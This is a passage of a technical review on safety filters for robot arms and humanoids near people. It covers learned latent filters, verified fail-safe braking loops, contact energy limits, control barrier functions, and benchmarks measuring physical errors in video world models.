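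In that test, a real arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and the team replayed successful and failed attempts with four filters across 480 runs. When the camera images were ten frames old, the new filter rescued twice as many failed attempts as the best competing filter. It took 40 milliseconds per step, about twice as long as the others but fast enough for 15 steps a second. In a simulated task with mismatched timing or delayed images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar.

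Cao and Bansal prove a loose limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the hardware settings, there is at least a 75% chance that this happens in no more than 62% of the steps in a 100-step run (45% plus an allowance of 17 percentage points for a run of that length). The method also reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong, and a worker's hand lunging at 4 m/s moves 27 cm between camera images.

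### AnySafe: a new constraint from an image

The filters described so far use a fixed definition of failure, so changing the rule requires training a new classifier and a new value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user supply an image of what must not happen. In its test on a real robot, an arm sweeps chocolates across a table with a brush. An image of chocolates in one corner sets the filter to keep them out of that corner, and a different image can later protect a different area.

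The world model's encoder turns the forbidden image into a latent state z_c, and the margin depends on how similar the current state is to z_c. Raw similarity is unreliable because two images can look alike for irrelevant reasons, so the team trained an extra network on pairs of images to make similarity reflect the distance between the relevant objects. The value function takes the current state and z_c, and any recorded image can serve as the forbidden one during training.

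In the simulated car task, the single adjustable filter was nearly as accurate as one trained for a fixed obstacle (94% compared with 97%, averaged over safe and unsafe states). Without the extra network, its accuracy fell to 76%. The adjustable filter's safety policy avoided the forbidden area from 92% of the starting points where this was possible.

The user can also change the size of the forbidden area without retraining the filter, by calibrating the similarity threshold on labelled examples. When failure was defined as coming within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m respectively, though individual runs could come closer.

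On the real arm, Agrawal and colleagues gave AnySafe a picture of chocolates between two areas for which they had trained fixed filters. AnySafe recognised the new area as forbidden, and none of the three fixed filters did. However, AnySafe assumes that the forbidden image resembles something in the world model's training data. Its extra network also needs many labels, which were object positions in the tests. To forbid a hand between the gripper and the bench, an engineer would need images with the hand's position marked.

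### Filters for rules about people

These methods are useful because people can label a hazard without writing a formula for it. A person watching a recording can easily mark when soup spills or a part starts to slip from the gripper, but writing an equation for either would be difficult. The value function also finds the earlier moment when the failure becomes unavoidable. Learned filters therefore suit handover problems such as unstable grips and loose contents.

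Learned margins are less suited to the standards' numeric limits. The handover requires a gap of 1.26 m at full speed, and a classifier trained on "too close" and "far enough" would only approximate that boundary. However, the margin in the equation doesn't have to be learned. UNISafe takes the smaller of two margins, and an engineer could do the same with a learned margin for spills and a calculated one for the gap. The calculated margin would still depend on the worker's position as estimated from the latent state, with the errors described earlier. None of these groups tried this.

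The average in the equation is a more serious problem near people, whose reactions vary. Suppose the arm moves towards a worker's hand, and the world model predicts a 95% chance that the worker will pull back, which has a value of 0.5, and a 5% chance that the arm will trap the hand, which has a value of −0.5. The average is 0.45, above the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 that Latent Safety Filters used, so the filter approves the movement. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy mention that the worst of several sampled outcomes could replace the average, but with ten samples there would still be a 60% chance that none included the trapped hand.

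A filter can also be too cautious because of what the latent state leaves out. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, group recorded actions into cells with similar latent states and movements. They then measure the overlap, which is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one unsafe action.

Suppose the latent state only weakly encodes whether a hand is behind the part, and 300 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least those 300 safe actions to block every recorded hazard. A classifier that uses the latent state directly can distinguish some of them from the unsafe actions in the same cell.

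Mootz and colleagues used the measure to compare three designs in a navigation task. A separate encoder, trained only on safety labels and run beside an unchanged world model, had the lowest overlap. With the same limit on accepted hazards, it also refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. For the handover, this suggests training an encoder specifically on hand positions. It could recover details that the world model discards, but not a hand missing from the camera images.

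The biggest obstacle is collecting examples of failure. The Skittles filter learned from 150 spills and the Jenga filter from 90 collapsed towers, but nobody can repeatedly trap people's hands to train a handover filter. Seo and colleagues tested training without such examples. In the simple car task, UNISafe learned only from safe drives and kept the car out of the forbidden area from 97% of starting points. In the block task, a version trained only on successful runs failed 28% of the time, barely better than the original filter's 30% and well above the 20% for UNISafe trained with failure examples. For a task as complicated as a handover, treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous is unlikely to be enough.

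Engineers could collect some examples of failure without hurting anyone. They could use a dummy hand with force sensors, label a frame as a failure while the robot and the person are still 30 cm apart, or photograph a real hand between the gripper and the bench with the arm switched off. But a dummy doesn't flinch, and a photograph doesn't show how fast a hand arrives or whether the person pulls it back. The world model would have to learn those movements from other data, and the value function would be least reliable in the situations where people could get hurt.

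The override can also be a hazard, because the learned safety policy moves the arm to wherever the predicted value is highest, which may be towards a second person whose position the model has wrong. At the bench, an engineer could let the learned filter prevent spills and dropped parts, but the stop that protects the worker should depend on their measured distance from the arm and on a tested braking motion.

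## Checking planned motion with a separate model of the robot

The stop that protects the worker can work without any learned component. A policy, or a planner that searches a world model, can propose the next motion while separate software checks whether the arm may carry it out. This software uses the arm's known shape, masses and braking limits, together with the worker's measured position. It doesn't use the world model's predictions, so as long as its own assumptions hold, a wrong prediction can waste time but can't make the arm unsafe.

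### The fail-safe loop

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe SARA shield, the system that later work combined with calibrated forecasts of human motion. On the real arm, it repeats these steps about 167 times a second:

1. Take the next piece of the proposed motion, one control cycle long.
2. Append a braking motion that brings the arm to a standstill along the same path.
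3. Compute every position that the arm and the person could occupy until the arm has stopped.
4. If the two sets stay apart, or any possible contact would be gentle enough, carry out the proposed piece.
5. Otherwise, follow the last braking motion that passed the check. This is the fail-safe trajectory.

The arm's set contains only the planned path and a small tracking error. The person's set is the worst-case one described earlier, which grows at 1.6 m/s.

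Suppose the loop at the bench repeats every 0.1 seconds, and the worker and the arm approach each other at their usual speeds. The gap can shrink by 1.10 m during one cycle of motion plus 0.4 seconds of braking. Without the margins, a gap of 1.40 m passes the check, and so does the 1.14 m that remains one cycle later. After another cycle the gap is 0.88 m, which fails. The arm then follows the braking motion from the previous check and stops with 4 cm to spare. If the worker turns away while the arm is braking, a later check can pass and the arm can speed up again.

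With a 6-millisecond cycle, as in SARA shield, the required gap would fall from 1.10 m to about 0.86 m, not counting sensing delay.

### Why the loop keeps the robot safe

The proof is by induction. It shows that the robot has a verified way to stop in the first cycle, and that having one in any cycle guarantees having one in the next.

The robot starts at a standstill, so its first verified stop is to stay there. Suppose it begins a later cycle with a verified stop. If the new check passes, the robot carries out one cycle of the proposed motion, which the check has just covered, and ends that cycle with the new braking motion available. If the check fails, the robot carries out one cycle of the old braking motion, which an earlier check covered, and the rest of that motion is still a verified stop. In both cases the cycle is safe and the next one begins with a verified stop, so the same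 reasoning applies to every later cycle.

The old check stays valid because the software computed a set that covered everywhere the person could go before the arm stopped.

This argument holds wherever the proposed motion comes from. The robot would still be safe if a policy proposed random motions, although it would get little done.

### Letting the arm touch someone gently

An arm that must never touch anyone while moving has to stop often. SARA shield also accepts a motion if the arm's kinetic energy at any possible contact is low enough. For a contact with link i of the arm, the energy is

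$$T_i=\tfrac12\,\dot q^{\top}E_i\,B(q)\,E_i\,\dot q$$

where q̇ contains the joint speeds and B is the arm's inertia matrix. E_i removes the joints beyond link i, because the wrist's rotation doesn't affect how fast the elbow moves.

The limit depends on whether the arm could clamp the body part, so the software checks whether the person's set touches both the arm and a fixed object, or two links of the arm. It rules out clamping if the gap between the surfaces stays wider than the body part, or if every point on the link is moving away from the other surface. Two hands can get stuck in a gap that is too wide to clamp one, so the software treats body parts that might touch each other as a single thicker part.

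The shape of the tool matters too. The speeds below assume the handover arm's effective mass of 12 kg.

| Shape that hits the hand | Limit if clamping is possible | Limit if the hand is free | Speeds for 12 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.49 J | 0.29 m/s for both |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 2.0 J | 0.09 and 0.58 m/s |
| Edge | 0.02 J | 0.375 J | 0.06 and 0.25 m/s |
| Sheet | 0.11 J | 0.9 J | 0.14 and 0.39 m/s |

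A bracket with a raw metal edge would be limited to 6 cm/s when approaching a hand on the bench and 25 cm/s when approaching a free hand.

The limits don't all protect against the same harm. A free hand may receive four times as much energy from a wedge as from a blunt surface because the two limits come from different sources. The blunt limits come from a draft of ISO 10218-2. The limits for sharp shapes against a free hand come from tests of skin damage, so a contact within them might still hurt. The team assumes that human skin behaves like the animal dew claws used in those tests.

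The energy limit for blunt contact with a clamped hand is 0.49 J. With the hand stiffness in the 2016 specification, this produces a force of about 271 N, which is just under the transient limit of 280 N but almost twice the clamping limit of 140 N. SARA shield limits only the first peak in force, so a separate reaction has to relieve the pressure afterwards. In the tests, a force sensor triggered that reaction within 0.1 seconds.

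Thumm and colleagues measured how much work the arm could still do. They recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary arm, then simulated the arm's motion around those recordings. The table shows what share of its normal motion the arm completed with a blunt tool.

| Method | Motion completed | Proven safe under the team's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
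| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 7% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 39% | No |
| Fail-safe loop, no contact while moving | 59% | Yes |
| Fail-safe loop, every contact treated as clamping | 82% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 93% | Yes |

The fixed speed of 0.25 m/s is not proven safe, because even a light arm holding a sharp tool can injure someone at that speed. The people in the recordings had no moving robot to react to, but a test on a real arm gave similar results, 94% for SARA shield and 56% for the loop without contact.

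The team also drove the arm into a force-measuring device 100 times, covering four tool shapes and five body parts, and no force exceeded its limit. They entered the body part's position by hand, so this tested control of the arm's energy but not the sensing of people. In another test, the arm hit a pendulum, which never gained more energy than the limit allowed. This is weaker evidence, because energy can be lost in a collision, so the arm may have had more than the pendulum gained.

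### The fastest motion that avoids moving contact

The loop without contact completed 59% of the motion, and a better algorithm might complete more. Fujii and Pham (2023), in *Time-Optimal Path Tracking with ISO Safety Guarantees*, show how much improvement is possible for an arm following a given path.

Their method divides the path into several hundred points. For each point, it computes in advance the speeds from which the arm could still stop there and how long the arm would take to arrive. During the motion, the software computes the earliest time a person could reach the arm at each point by dividing the distance to the person by the person's maximum speed. It then selects the farthest stopping point for which the arm would reach every point along the way before the person could. The arm moves as fast as it can while still able to stop there.

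They prove that for any strictly faster motion, some movement of the person leads to a collision while the robot is moving. Suppose another method commands a higher speed at the next point. If the arm's limits on speed, acceleration or torque set the original speed, the arm can't move faster. If the need to stop at the chosen point set it, a faster arm could only stop at a later point. But the original method chose the farthest safe stopping point, so a person could reach the arm before it stops at any later one.

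The result applies to one path and assumes that only the person's maximum speed is known. An arm on a different path might finish sooner. Fujii and Pham note that their method can include a forecast of the person's motion, but they chose not to rely on one because a hand can accelerate at up to 6 m/s².

However, a collision with a moving robot can be very mild. Without reaction time or margins, the handover arm can stop from 1.0 m/s just in time if it starts braking at a gap of 0.84 m. If it starts at 0.80 m, the worker could touch it while it is still moving, but only at about 0.06 m/s. The proof shows that no faster motion can rule out contact with the moving robot, but it leaves open whether a faster motion could avoid harm. SARA shield gains most of its extra productivity from such faster, harmless motions.

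Fujii and Pham tested the method only in simulation. A six-jointed arm worked among up to six obstacles moving at 1.6 m/s, and each speed decision took at most 6 milliseconds. Preparing a new path took 0.4 seconds, which may be too slow for a learned policy that changes its path several times a second. When the arm followed someone along its path, it repeatedly accelerated and braked as hard as it could. That is the fastest safe motion, but it would probably alarm a worker.

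### Control barrier functions and sideways corrections

A control barrier function offers another way to restrict a proposed motion. It is a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't, such as the gap minus the required distance. The filter accepts only commands for which

$$\dot h \ge -a\,h$$

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and a is a positive constant. With a = 2 per second, h may shrink at up to 1.0 m/s when it is 0.5 m and at up to 0.2 m/s when it is 0.1 m. At zero it may not shrink at all. As long as the robot obeys the condition, h stays above its starting value multiplied by e^(−at), so it never becomes negative.

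If the policy's command breaks the condition, the filter usually picks the closest command that satisfies it, which often points in a different direction. Suppose the policy moves the gripper straight ahead at 0.50 m/s, a stationary hand is 45 degrees to the left of its path, and h has fallen to 5 cm. The gripper is approaching the hand at 0.35 m/s, but the condition allows only 0.10 m/s. The smallest correction removes the excess speed toward the hand, so the gripper moves ahead at 0.32 m/s and drifts to the right at 0.18 m/s. Braking along the path would instead slow the gripper to 0.14 m/s and keep it on course.

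The drift is harmless for a planner that can compute a new route from anywhere, but it causes problems for policies trained by imitation. The cameras now show the gripper in positions that never appeared in the demonstrations, so the policy's next command may be poor, and the filter may have to correct it too.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) tests this with diffusion policies, which produce a sequence of actions by gradually refining random noise. Its filter, PACS, turns each sequence into a smooth path through the policy's planned joint positions. PACS then runs the fail-safe loop and changes only how fast the arm moves along the path. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs still look normal when the arm slows or stops.

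In simulation, an arm did three tasks while a ball moved across the table. The table gives success rates over 100 attempts per task.

| Method | Lift a cube | Move a can | Fit a square nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| Joint-space paths, no filter | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Control barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, no moving contact | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
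| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

PACS's success rate was 68 percentage points higher than the control barrier function's. Braking barely lowered it, since the same paths succeeded 70% of the time without a filter. The original controller succeeded 91% of the time, so converting the policy's commands into joint paths reduced success, especially in the most precise task.

The gap is probably this large partly because the baseline was weak. The filter failed 89% of the time at lifting a cube, and the team tested only one design. The barrier condition also doesn't require the robot to leave its path. A filter that could change only the speed along the path would also brake, as long as braking was enough to satisfy the condition. The experiment is therefore better evidence against leaving the path than against barrier functions in general.

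The difference was smaller on a real Franka arm that sorted blocks while a person took some of them from the table. PACS succeeded in 80% of 30 attempts and the control barrier function in 43%. Plots of the gripper's path showed that the barrier function pushed the gripper out of the region the demonstrations covered.

Römer and colleagues also tested PACS on taking blocks from a moving hand and putting a fork into a mouth. The fork had an energy limit of only 0.001 J, and the measured trials used a printed face. Across all the real tasks, the policies succeeded 79% of the time without PACS and 80% with it. They broke the safety rule in 56% of time steps without PACS and in none with it. A violation means that contact above the energy limit was possible, whether or not the arm hit anyone.

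Braking along the path can't steer the arm around an obstacle that stays in the way. If the worker leans on the bench in front of the gripper, PACS waits until the worker moves or the policy proposes another path.

### Filtering a humanoid's motion

A humanoid often has to change its path rather than stop, because stopping abruptly mid-step can make it fall. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) presents ConstrainedMimic, which applies control barrier functions to a learned whole-body motion policy. The policy receives a reference motion, such as a person's recorded movements adapted to the robot's body, and outputs joint targets.

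ConstrainedMimic can filter both the policy's input and its output. The input filter uses the robot's geometry to remove unsafe parts of the reference. The output filter uses a full model of masses, motor torques and foot contacts, and prioritizes preserving the forces under the feet so that the robot keeps its balance. Neither filter requires retraining the policy.

In one simulated test, the reference made the robot's arms collide with its own body. In the other, the robot swung its hand down towards a table and had to stop above it. The team ran 100 trials of each at varying speeds. Each cell below gives the result for the TWIST2 policy, then for SONIC.

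| Filter | Frames with a self-collision | Frames with the hand too low | Average deepest violation of the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6%, 37.7% | 20.6%, 18.9% | 424 mm, 253 mm |
| Input only | 8.5%, 7.5% | 12.6%, 7.6% | 100 mm, 65 mm |
| Output only | 0.35%, 1.24% | 0.28%, 3.10% | 0.1 mm, 6.0 mm |
| Both | 0.02%, 0.00% | 0.05%, 0.29% | 0.02 mm, 0.25 mm |

Giving the policy a safe reference is not enough, because momentum carries the hand past it. A safe plan from a world model can likewise become an unsafe motion if the controller overshoots. On a real Unitree G1, the output filter alone also allowed small violations during fast motion because the model of the robot was slightly wrong. Filtering both the reference and the output worked best.

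These results have no proof like the one for the fail-safe loop. The barrier condition keeps the robot safe only if some available command satisfies it at every moment. The fail-safe loop always has such a command because it carries a verified stop. ConstrainedMimic looks only one step ahead, and if no command satisfies every condition, the software permits a violation and keeps it small.

Morton and colleagues show how this can go wrong when a humanoid walks under a bar at head height. The robot can bend forwards, which works, or backwards, which avoids the bar but makes it fall. The barrier condition doesn't identify which direction leads to a fall, so a person or a higher-level planner has to choose. In the experiments, the software also had the exact positions of obstacles, and nobody shared the workspace with the robot.

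Developers can apply the same condition during training instead. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the discrete-step version, in which h may lose at most a fixed fraction of its value per step. Commands that break this limit add a cost during training, and no filter checks the policy's commands afterwards. As with the cost budgets described earlier, this makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

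### When the assumptions are wrong

The fail-safe loop's guarantee holds only if its assumptions about sensing, human speed and the robot are correct. In the bench example, the arm stopped 4 cm from the worker. The table shows what happens if one assumption fails. The faster-hand case begins at the last successful check.

| What differs from the assumption | Speed of the arm when the worker reaches it |
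|---|---|
| Nothing | Already stopped |
| The worker's hand moves at 2.0 m/s instead of 1.6 | 0.19 m/s |
| A heavy part reduces braking from 2.5 to 2.0 m/s² | 0.20 m/s |
| The camera places the worker 25 cm too far away | 0.31 m/s |
| The camera misses the worker | 1.0 m/s |

The worst error is failing to detect a person. The SARA shield experiments used motion-capture markers, which made detection easy. The proof also requires a known maximum for the measurement error, so a small average error isn't enough.

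The error in the robot model is easier to fix. An engineer can measure the arm's braking with different loads and use the worst result. But a learned policy may pick up something heavier than anyone tested, so the software needs a limit on the load or a way to weigh it. The software also needs the shape of the object the arm is holding.

The energy limits also assume that the person doesn't move into the contact in a harmful way. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg moving at 1.6 m/s has 0.77 J of kinetic energy, more than the 0.49 J limit for a blunt contact. A worker can therefore hurt a hand by hitting a stationary robot arm, and no control method for the arm can prevent that.

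### When stopping is unsafe

The induction also assumes that a stopped robot is safe. This is usually true for an empty arm in free space. But if the arm has pressed a person's hand against the bench, locking the joints keeps the hand trapped, so the arm has to back off or relax instead.

Hot liquid poses a different problem because the stop itself can cause harm by spilling it. In the water-carrying experiment that Tsai and colleagues cite, the gentler stop took 0.14 seconds longer, during which a worker walks another 22 cm. The fail-safe loop can handle this if it uses the gentle stop as its braking motion. The induction still works, but the arm has to start braking earlier. The software also needs input on whether the cup is full, since the fast stop is fine for an empty one. If a person appears so suddenly that only the fast stop would avoid a collision, the robot needs a rule for choosing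 between hitting the person and spilling the liquid. Tsai and colleagues would put avoiding the person first and then limit the spill.

A balancing humanoid is a harder case because cutting its power could drop it onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Its fail-safe trajectory would have to include any footsteps it needs to come to rest, and the software would have to verify all of them. If coming to rest takes one second, a worker can walk 1.6 m in that time. Even when standing still, the robot needs working motors and sensors to keep its balance, unlike an arm with its brakes on.

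Standing still may not be enough to avoid a collision either. Morton and colleagues simulated an obstacle moving towards a humanoid at rest, and the robot could not avoid it with both feet fixed to the floor. They added a simpler barrier function that treats the robot as a point moving across the floor and determines when it should step away. They describe this as safe in most cases but not as a firm guarantee.

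## How far learned predictions respect physics and rules

The fail-safe loop can protect a worker without using the world model's predictions, but it covers only the hazards that engineers designed it to handle. A planner that must avoid dropping a part, or a latent filter that must prevent a spill, still relies on those predictions. Recent studies have measured how often such predictions break the laws of physics, though mostly for robots that handle objects with nobody nearby.

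### Physical errors in generated robot videos

Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WorldPhy*, gave 13 video models the same 300 tasks. Each task consists of a picture of a robot and a written instruction, such as lifting a cup and carrying it to the back of the table. The model generates a video of the robot following the instruction, and the video scores 0 or 1 on each of six physical criteria:

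- Robots and objects don't appear, vanish or turn into something else.
- Shapes and materials stay plausible.
- Joints, hinges and rails move only as their construction allows.
- Solid things don't pass through each other.
- Objects respond to the robot only through real contact (contact causality).
- Objects rest, fall and stop as their support and the forces on them require (support dynamics).

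A seventh score records whether the video follows the instruction. The table shows average scores for some of the models.

| Model | Solid things stay apart | Contact causality | Support dynamics | Follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| MiniMax H3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
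| Cosmos 3 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

All 13 models scored lowest on contact causality and support dynamics. In one video from MiniMax H3, a cup rises with the gripper despite a visible gap between the cup and the fingertips. A planner that relied on a similar rollout at the bench would plan as if the arm had a firm grip on the part.

Such errors are easy to overlook because the videos usually end as instructed. Cosmos 3 followed the instruction in 89% of its videos but met the contact criterion in only 58%, so at least 31% reached the right result through impossible contact. The six best models all scored lowest on views from the robot's wrist camera, which would be closest to a worker's hand during a handover.

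The scores are less precise than the paper's four decimal places suggest, because they come from an automatic judge trained on human ratings. On held-out videos, the judge agreed with people 70% of the time on contact and 66% on support. If it failed 34% of good videos and passed 34% of bad ones, no model could score above 0.66. The best models did score higher, so the judge is either more accurate on their videos or too lenient with them. The models also received only text and a picture, with no robot actions, so the test measures how well their videos follow physics in general, not whether they predict the result of a particular motion.

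In *RoboProbe*, Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label 761 generated videos for five kinds of violation. The annotators agreed on 86% to 95% of the videos, depending on the violation, and settled the rest by discussion. The table gives the resulting share of each model's videos with a violation.

| Model | Object moves without contact | Object appears, duplicates or vanishes | Solid things pass through each other | Robot link bends or stretches | Rigid object changes shape |
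|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 20% | 13% | 11% | 74% | 24% |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 37% | 14% | 15% | 75% | 33% |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 43% | 16% | 11% | 92% | 29% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 45% | 30% | 22% | 56% | 47% |
| Wan2.2 5B | 81% | 56% | 53% | 82% | 58% |

The most common violation, a deformed robot, matters least for a distance check, because software can compute the arm's position from its joint angles and known shape. Predictions in which an object moves without contact or disappears are harder to correct from other information.

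The two studies report different rates of contact errors for the three models they both tested. The scores in *WorldPhy* imply contact violations in 42% of videos from Cosmos 3, 40% from HunyuanVideo and 44% from Wan2.2 5B. The annotators for *RoboProbe* found them in 20%, 45% and 81%, respectively. The studies used different tasks and slightly different definitions of a contact error, and only *RoboProbe* based its rates directly on human labels. Contact errors were common in both studies, but neither provides a rate that an engineer could apply to a new task such as the handover.

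### Detecting the errors automatically

Nobody can inspect every rollout by eye, so Yang and colleagues also built an automatic detector. It tracks the objects and the robot, reconstructs parts of the scene in 3D, and queries a vision-language model about suspicious frames.

The study rates detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen video with a violation higher than a randomly chosen video without one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, a detector might give scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two videos with violations, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three videos without. Of the six possible pairs of one video with a violation and one without, only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

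The detector averaged 0.894 over the five kinds of violation. The best general vision-language model, Gemini 4 Argon, reached 0.828 when given 16 evenly spaced frames. The detector therefore ranks about one pair in nine wrongly, compared with one in six for Gemini. For solid objects that pass through each other, Gemini improved from 0.781 to 0.894 when geometric measurements selected the frames, since a penetration may last only a few frames.

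Even when a detector ranks videos well, someone must choose the score that triggers an alarm. With thresholds tuned on the same set of videos, the detector flagged 8% to 18% of real recordings, which the study treats as free of violations, depending on the violation. It caught 92% of cases where solid objects passed through each other, but it flagged 30% of the videos from Cosmos 3 Nano, while people found the error in 11%. If it caught 92% of that model's errors too, about two thirds of its alarms on those videos were false. On a separate set of videos labeled by other people, its AUROC was only 0.76 to 0.79 for the three violations tested, slightly better than Gemini's.

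The detector processes whole videos and makes paid calls to a commercial model, so it is better suited to checking recorded rollouts than to running in a control loop. It also checks only whether a video is physically possible. A rollout in which the arm hits the worker could pass all five tests if the collision looked realistic, and so could one in which the worker stops one metre earlier than the real worker will.

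### Tests with people in the scene

None of the criteria in these two studies concerns distance to a person or contact with one. Seedance 2.0's interface rejected seven of the 300 tasks in *WorldPhy* because it flagged human faces in the pictures, which could be a problem for anyone using a commercial model to predict a handover. In *RoboProbe*, the count of bent robot links excludes 95 videos in which a different robot arm or a human hand did the task instead of the original robot.

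*HRIBench* (2026) measures the clearance between a robot and a person, but it tests human-robot collaboration in a simulator with generated human motion and approximate contact. According to the paper, the benchmark is not a real-world safety evaluation. The collision benchmark from Wang and colleagues, described earlier, includes contact with a simulated person, but it tests vision-language models instead of world models. The clips for its warning task end between 0.17 and 0.67 seconds before contact. The arm in the handover needs 0.5 seconds to react and stop, so a correct answer would often come too late.

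*Non-penetrating World Models* (2026) provides a useful design for a better test, although its obstacles aren't people. In most tests of interactive world models, the commands steer around obstacles. By the paper's count, they lead into a visible obstacle in only 13 of the 158 navigation cases in the WBench benchmark. The new test has 100 routes that lead into a solid obstacle and 50 that are clear. A model loses points if it predicts movement through an obstacle or a stop on a clear route. For the handover, an engineer could combine motions that press a dummy hand against the bench with motions that pass close to the hand.

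No published benchmark seems to measure how accurately a world model predicts the distance between a robot arm and a person, or the force when they touch.

### What the Veo study showed

A predicted video can look physically possible without matching what really happens. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team compared a video model's predictions with results on real robots. The model ranked eight policy versions well but predicted success rates that were too low. The main test covered five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with each policy acting once inside the video model and once on the real robot from the same starting scene.

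The team scored the video model's ranking of the policies by its mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they found the other policies that the model ranks on the wrong side of it and took the largest difference in real success rate. They then averaged these differences over all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time, and the video model predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. The model swaps the second and third policies, whose real rates differ by 0.05. The mean maximum rank violation is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.03, which is close to the perfect score of 0 even though every predicted rate is 20 to 30 percentage points too low.

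The real results followed this pattern. Such a model can help a developer choose between two policies, but a safety limit is absolute, and the safer of the two may still break it.

The team also tested its strongest policy in altered scenes, with a different background, small or large soft toys added as distractions, or a new object for the robot to move. The video model correctly predicted that a new object would hurt performance most and that the toys would hurt it least. The rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, though with so few conditions the correlation is weak evidence. The videos also suggested that many of the failures with new objects happened because the policy reached for something familiar, such as a banana, when the instruction named a pink brush.

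For the safety tests, the team generated scenes with a hazard and had Gemini 2.5 Pro select those in which the danger depended on both the image and the instruction. The report shows two cases, both with the same policy. One is the contact with a human hand described earlier, and in the other the policy closes a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The real robot repeated both mistakes in scenes rebuilt with props. The project website has more examples, but the report does not give the number of scenes tested or the share with unsafe behaviour.

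Two confirmed cases don't measure how often the video model fails to predict a danger. To measure that, the team would also have had to rebuild scenes in which the generated video looked safe and check whether the real robot touched the hand.

### Errors that grow over a rollout

One cause of wrong predictions is that every step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough formula for the growth of the error. Let ε be the largest error that the model adds in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing error. Then the error e obeys

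$$e_{t+1}\le L\,e_t+\varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad e_H\le \varepsilon\,\big(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1}\big)=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

after H steps from a correct starting state. The last form applies when L isn't 1. If L is 1, the errors simply add up to εH. The table shows the largest possible error for a model that adds up to 1 cm per step, with steps of 0.1 seconds.

| Factor L | After 0.5 s | After 1 s | After 2 s |
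|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 cm | 4.5 cm | 4.9 cm |
| 1.0 | 5 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.1 | 6.1 cm | 16 cm | 57 cm |
| 1.3 | 9.0 cm | 43 cm | 6.3 m |

L is below 1 when motion settles, as when a part slides into a tray and comes to rest against its edge, and above 1 when small differences decide the outcome. For example, a part held by the gripper near its tipping point may stay or fall depending on a millimetre's difference in position, so a tiny error early in the rollout can change the rest of the prediction.

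These are upper limits, so real errors may grow less. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models on simple simulated tasks. One of them, MoSim, had relatively low errors at first, but they grew exponentially over longer rollouts. The other three models' errors depended less on rollout length. In a task with a spinning object, the errors fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

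How long a rollout needs to be depends on its use. Checking that the arm can stop in time requires only the next 0.5 seconds or so, when the error in most rows of the table is still below 7 cm. Planning to slow the arm two seconds before the worker arrives requires a much longer rollout. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several remedies, including shorter rollouts, estimates of the model's uncertainty and regular corrections from new observations. Corrections help only after the robot has started to move, so it still has to choose its first action from an uncorrected rollout.

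Because errors build up in different ways, a model's one-step accuracy may be a poor guide to its value for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduced *LeWorldModel* on the simulated TwoRoom task and compared three trained versions, whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. On the longer version of the task, which allowed 50 steps, the least accurate model reached the goal in 54% of 50 attempts. The other two reached it in 12% and 20%, worse than random actions. Three models on one task can't show that less accurate models generally plan better, but in this case choosing the model with the smallest one-step error could have meant choosing the worst planner.

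### Training data with few accidents

Developers train world models mostly on recordings in which the robot succeeds, because they often discard failed attempts. A model can then learn that a gripper that approaches a cup ends up holding it, whatever the gripper actually does. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this optimism bias and define it as

$$OB = P(\text{the model predicts success}\mid\text{the action really fails})$$

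The test for optimism bias starts with a sequence of actions that worked and changes it so that the task should fail. The gripper may hold too weakly, let go too early, tilt, overshoot, vibrate against the object or let it slip on the way. The starting image stays the same. A model with an optimism bias of 0.3 would still show the task succeeding in 30% of these cases.

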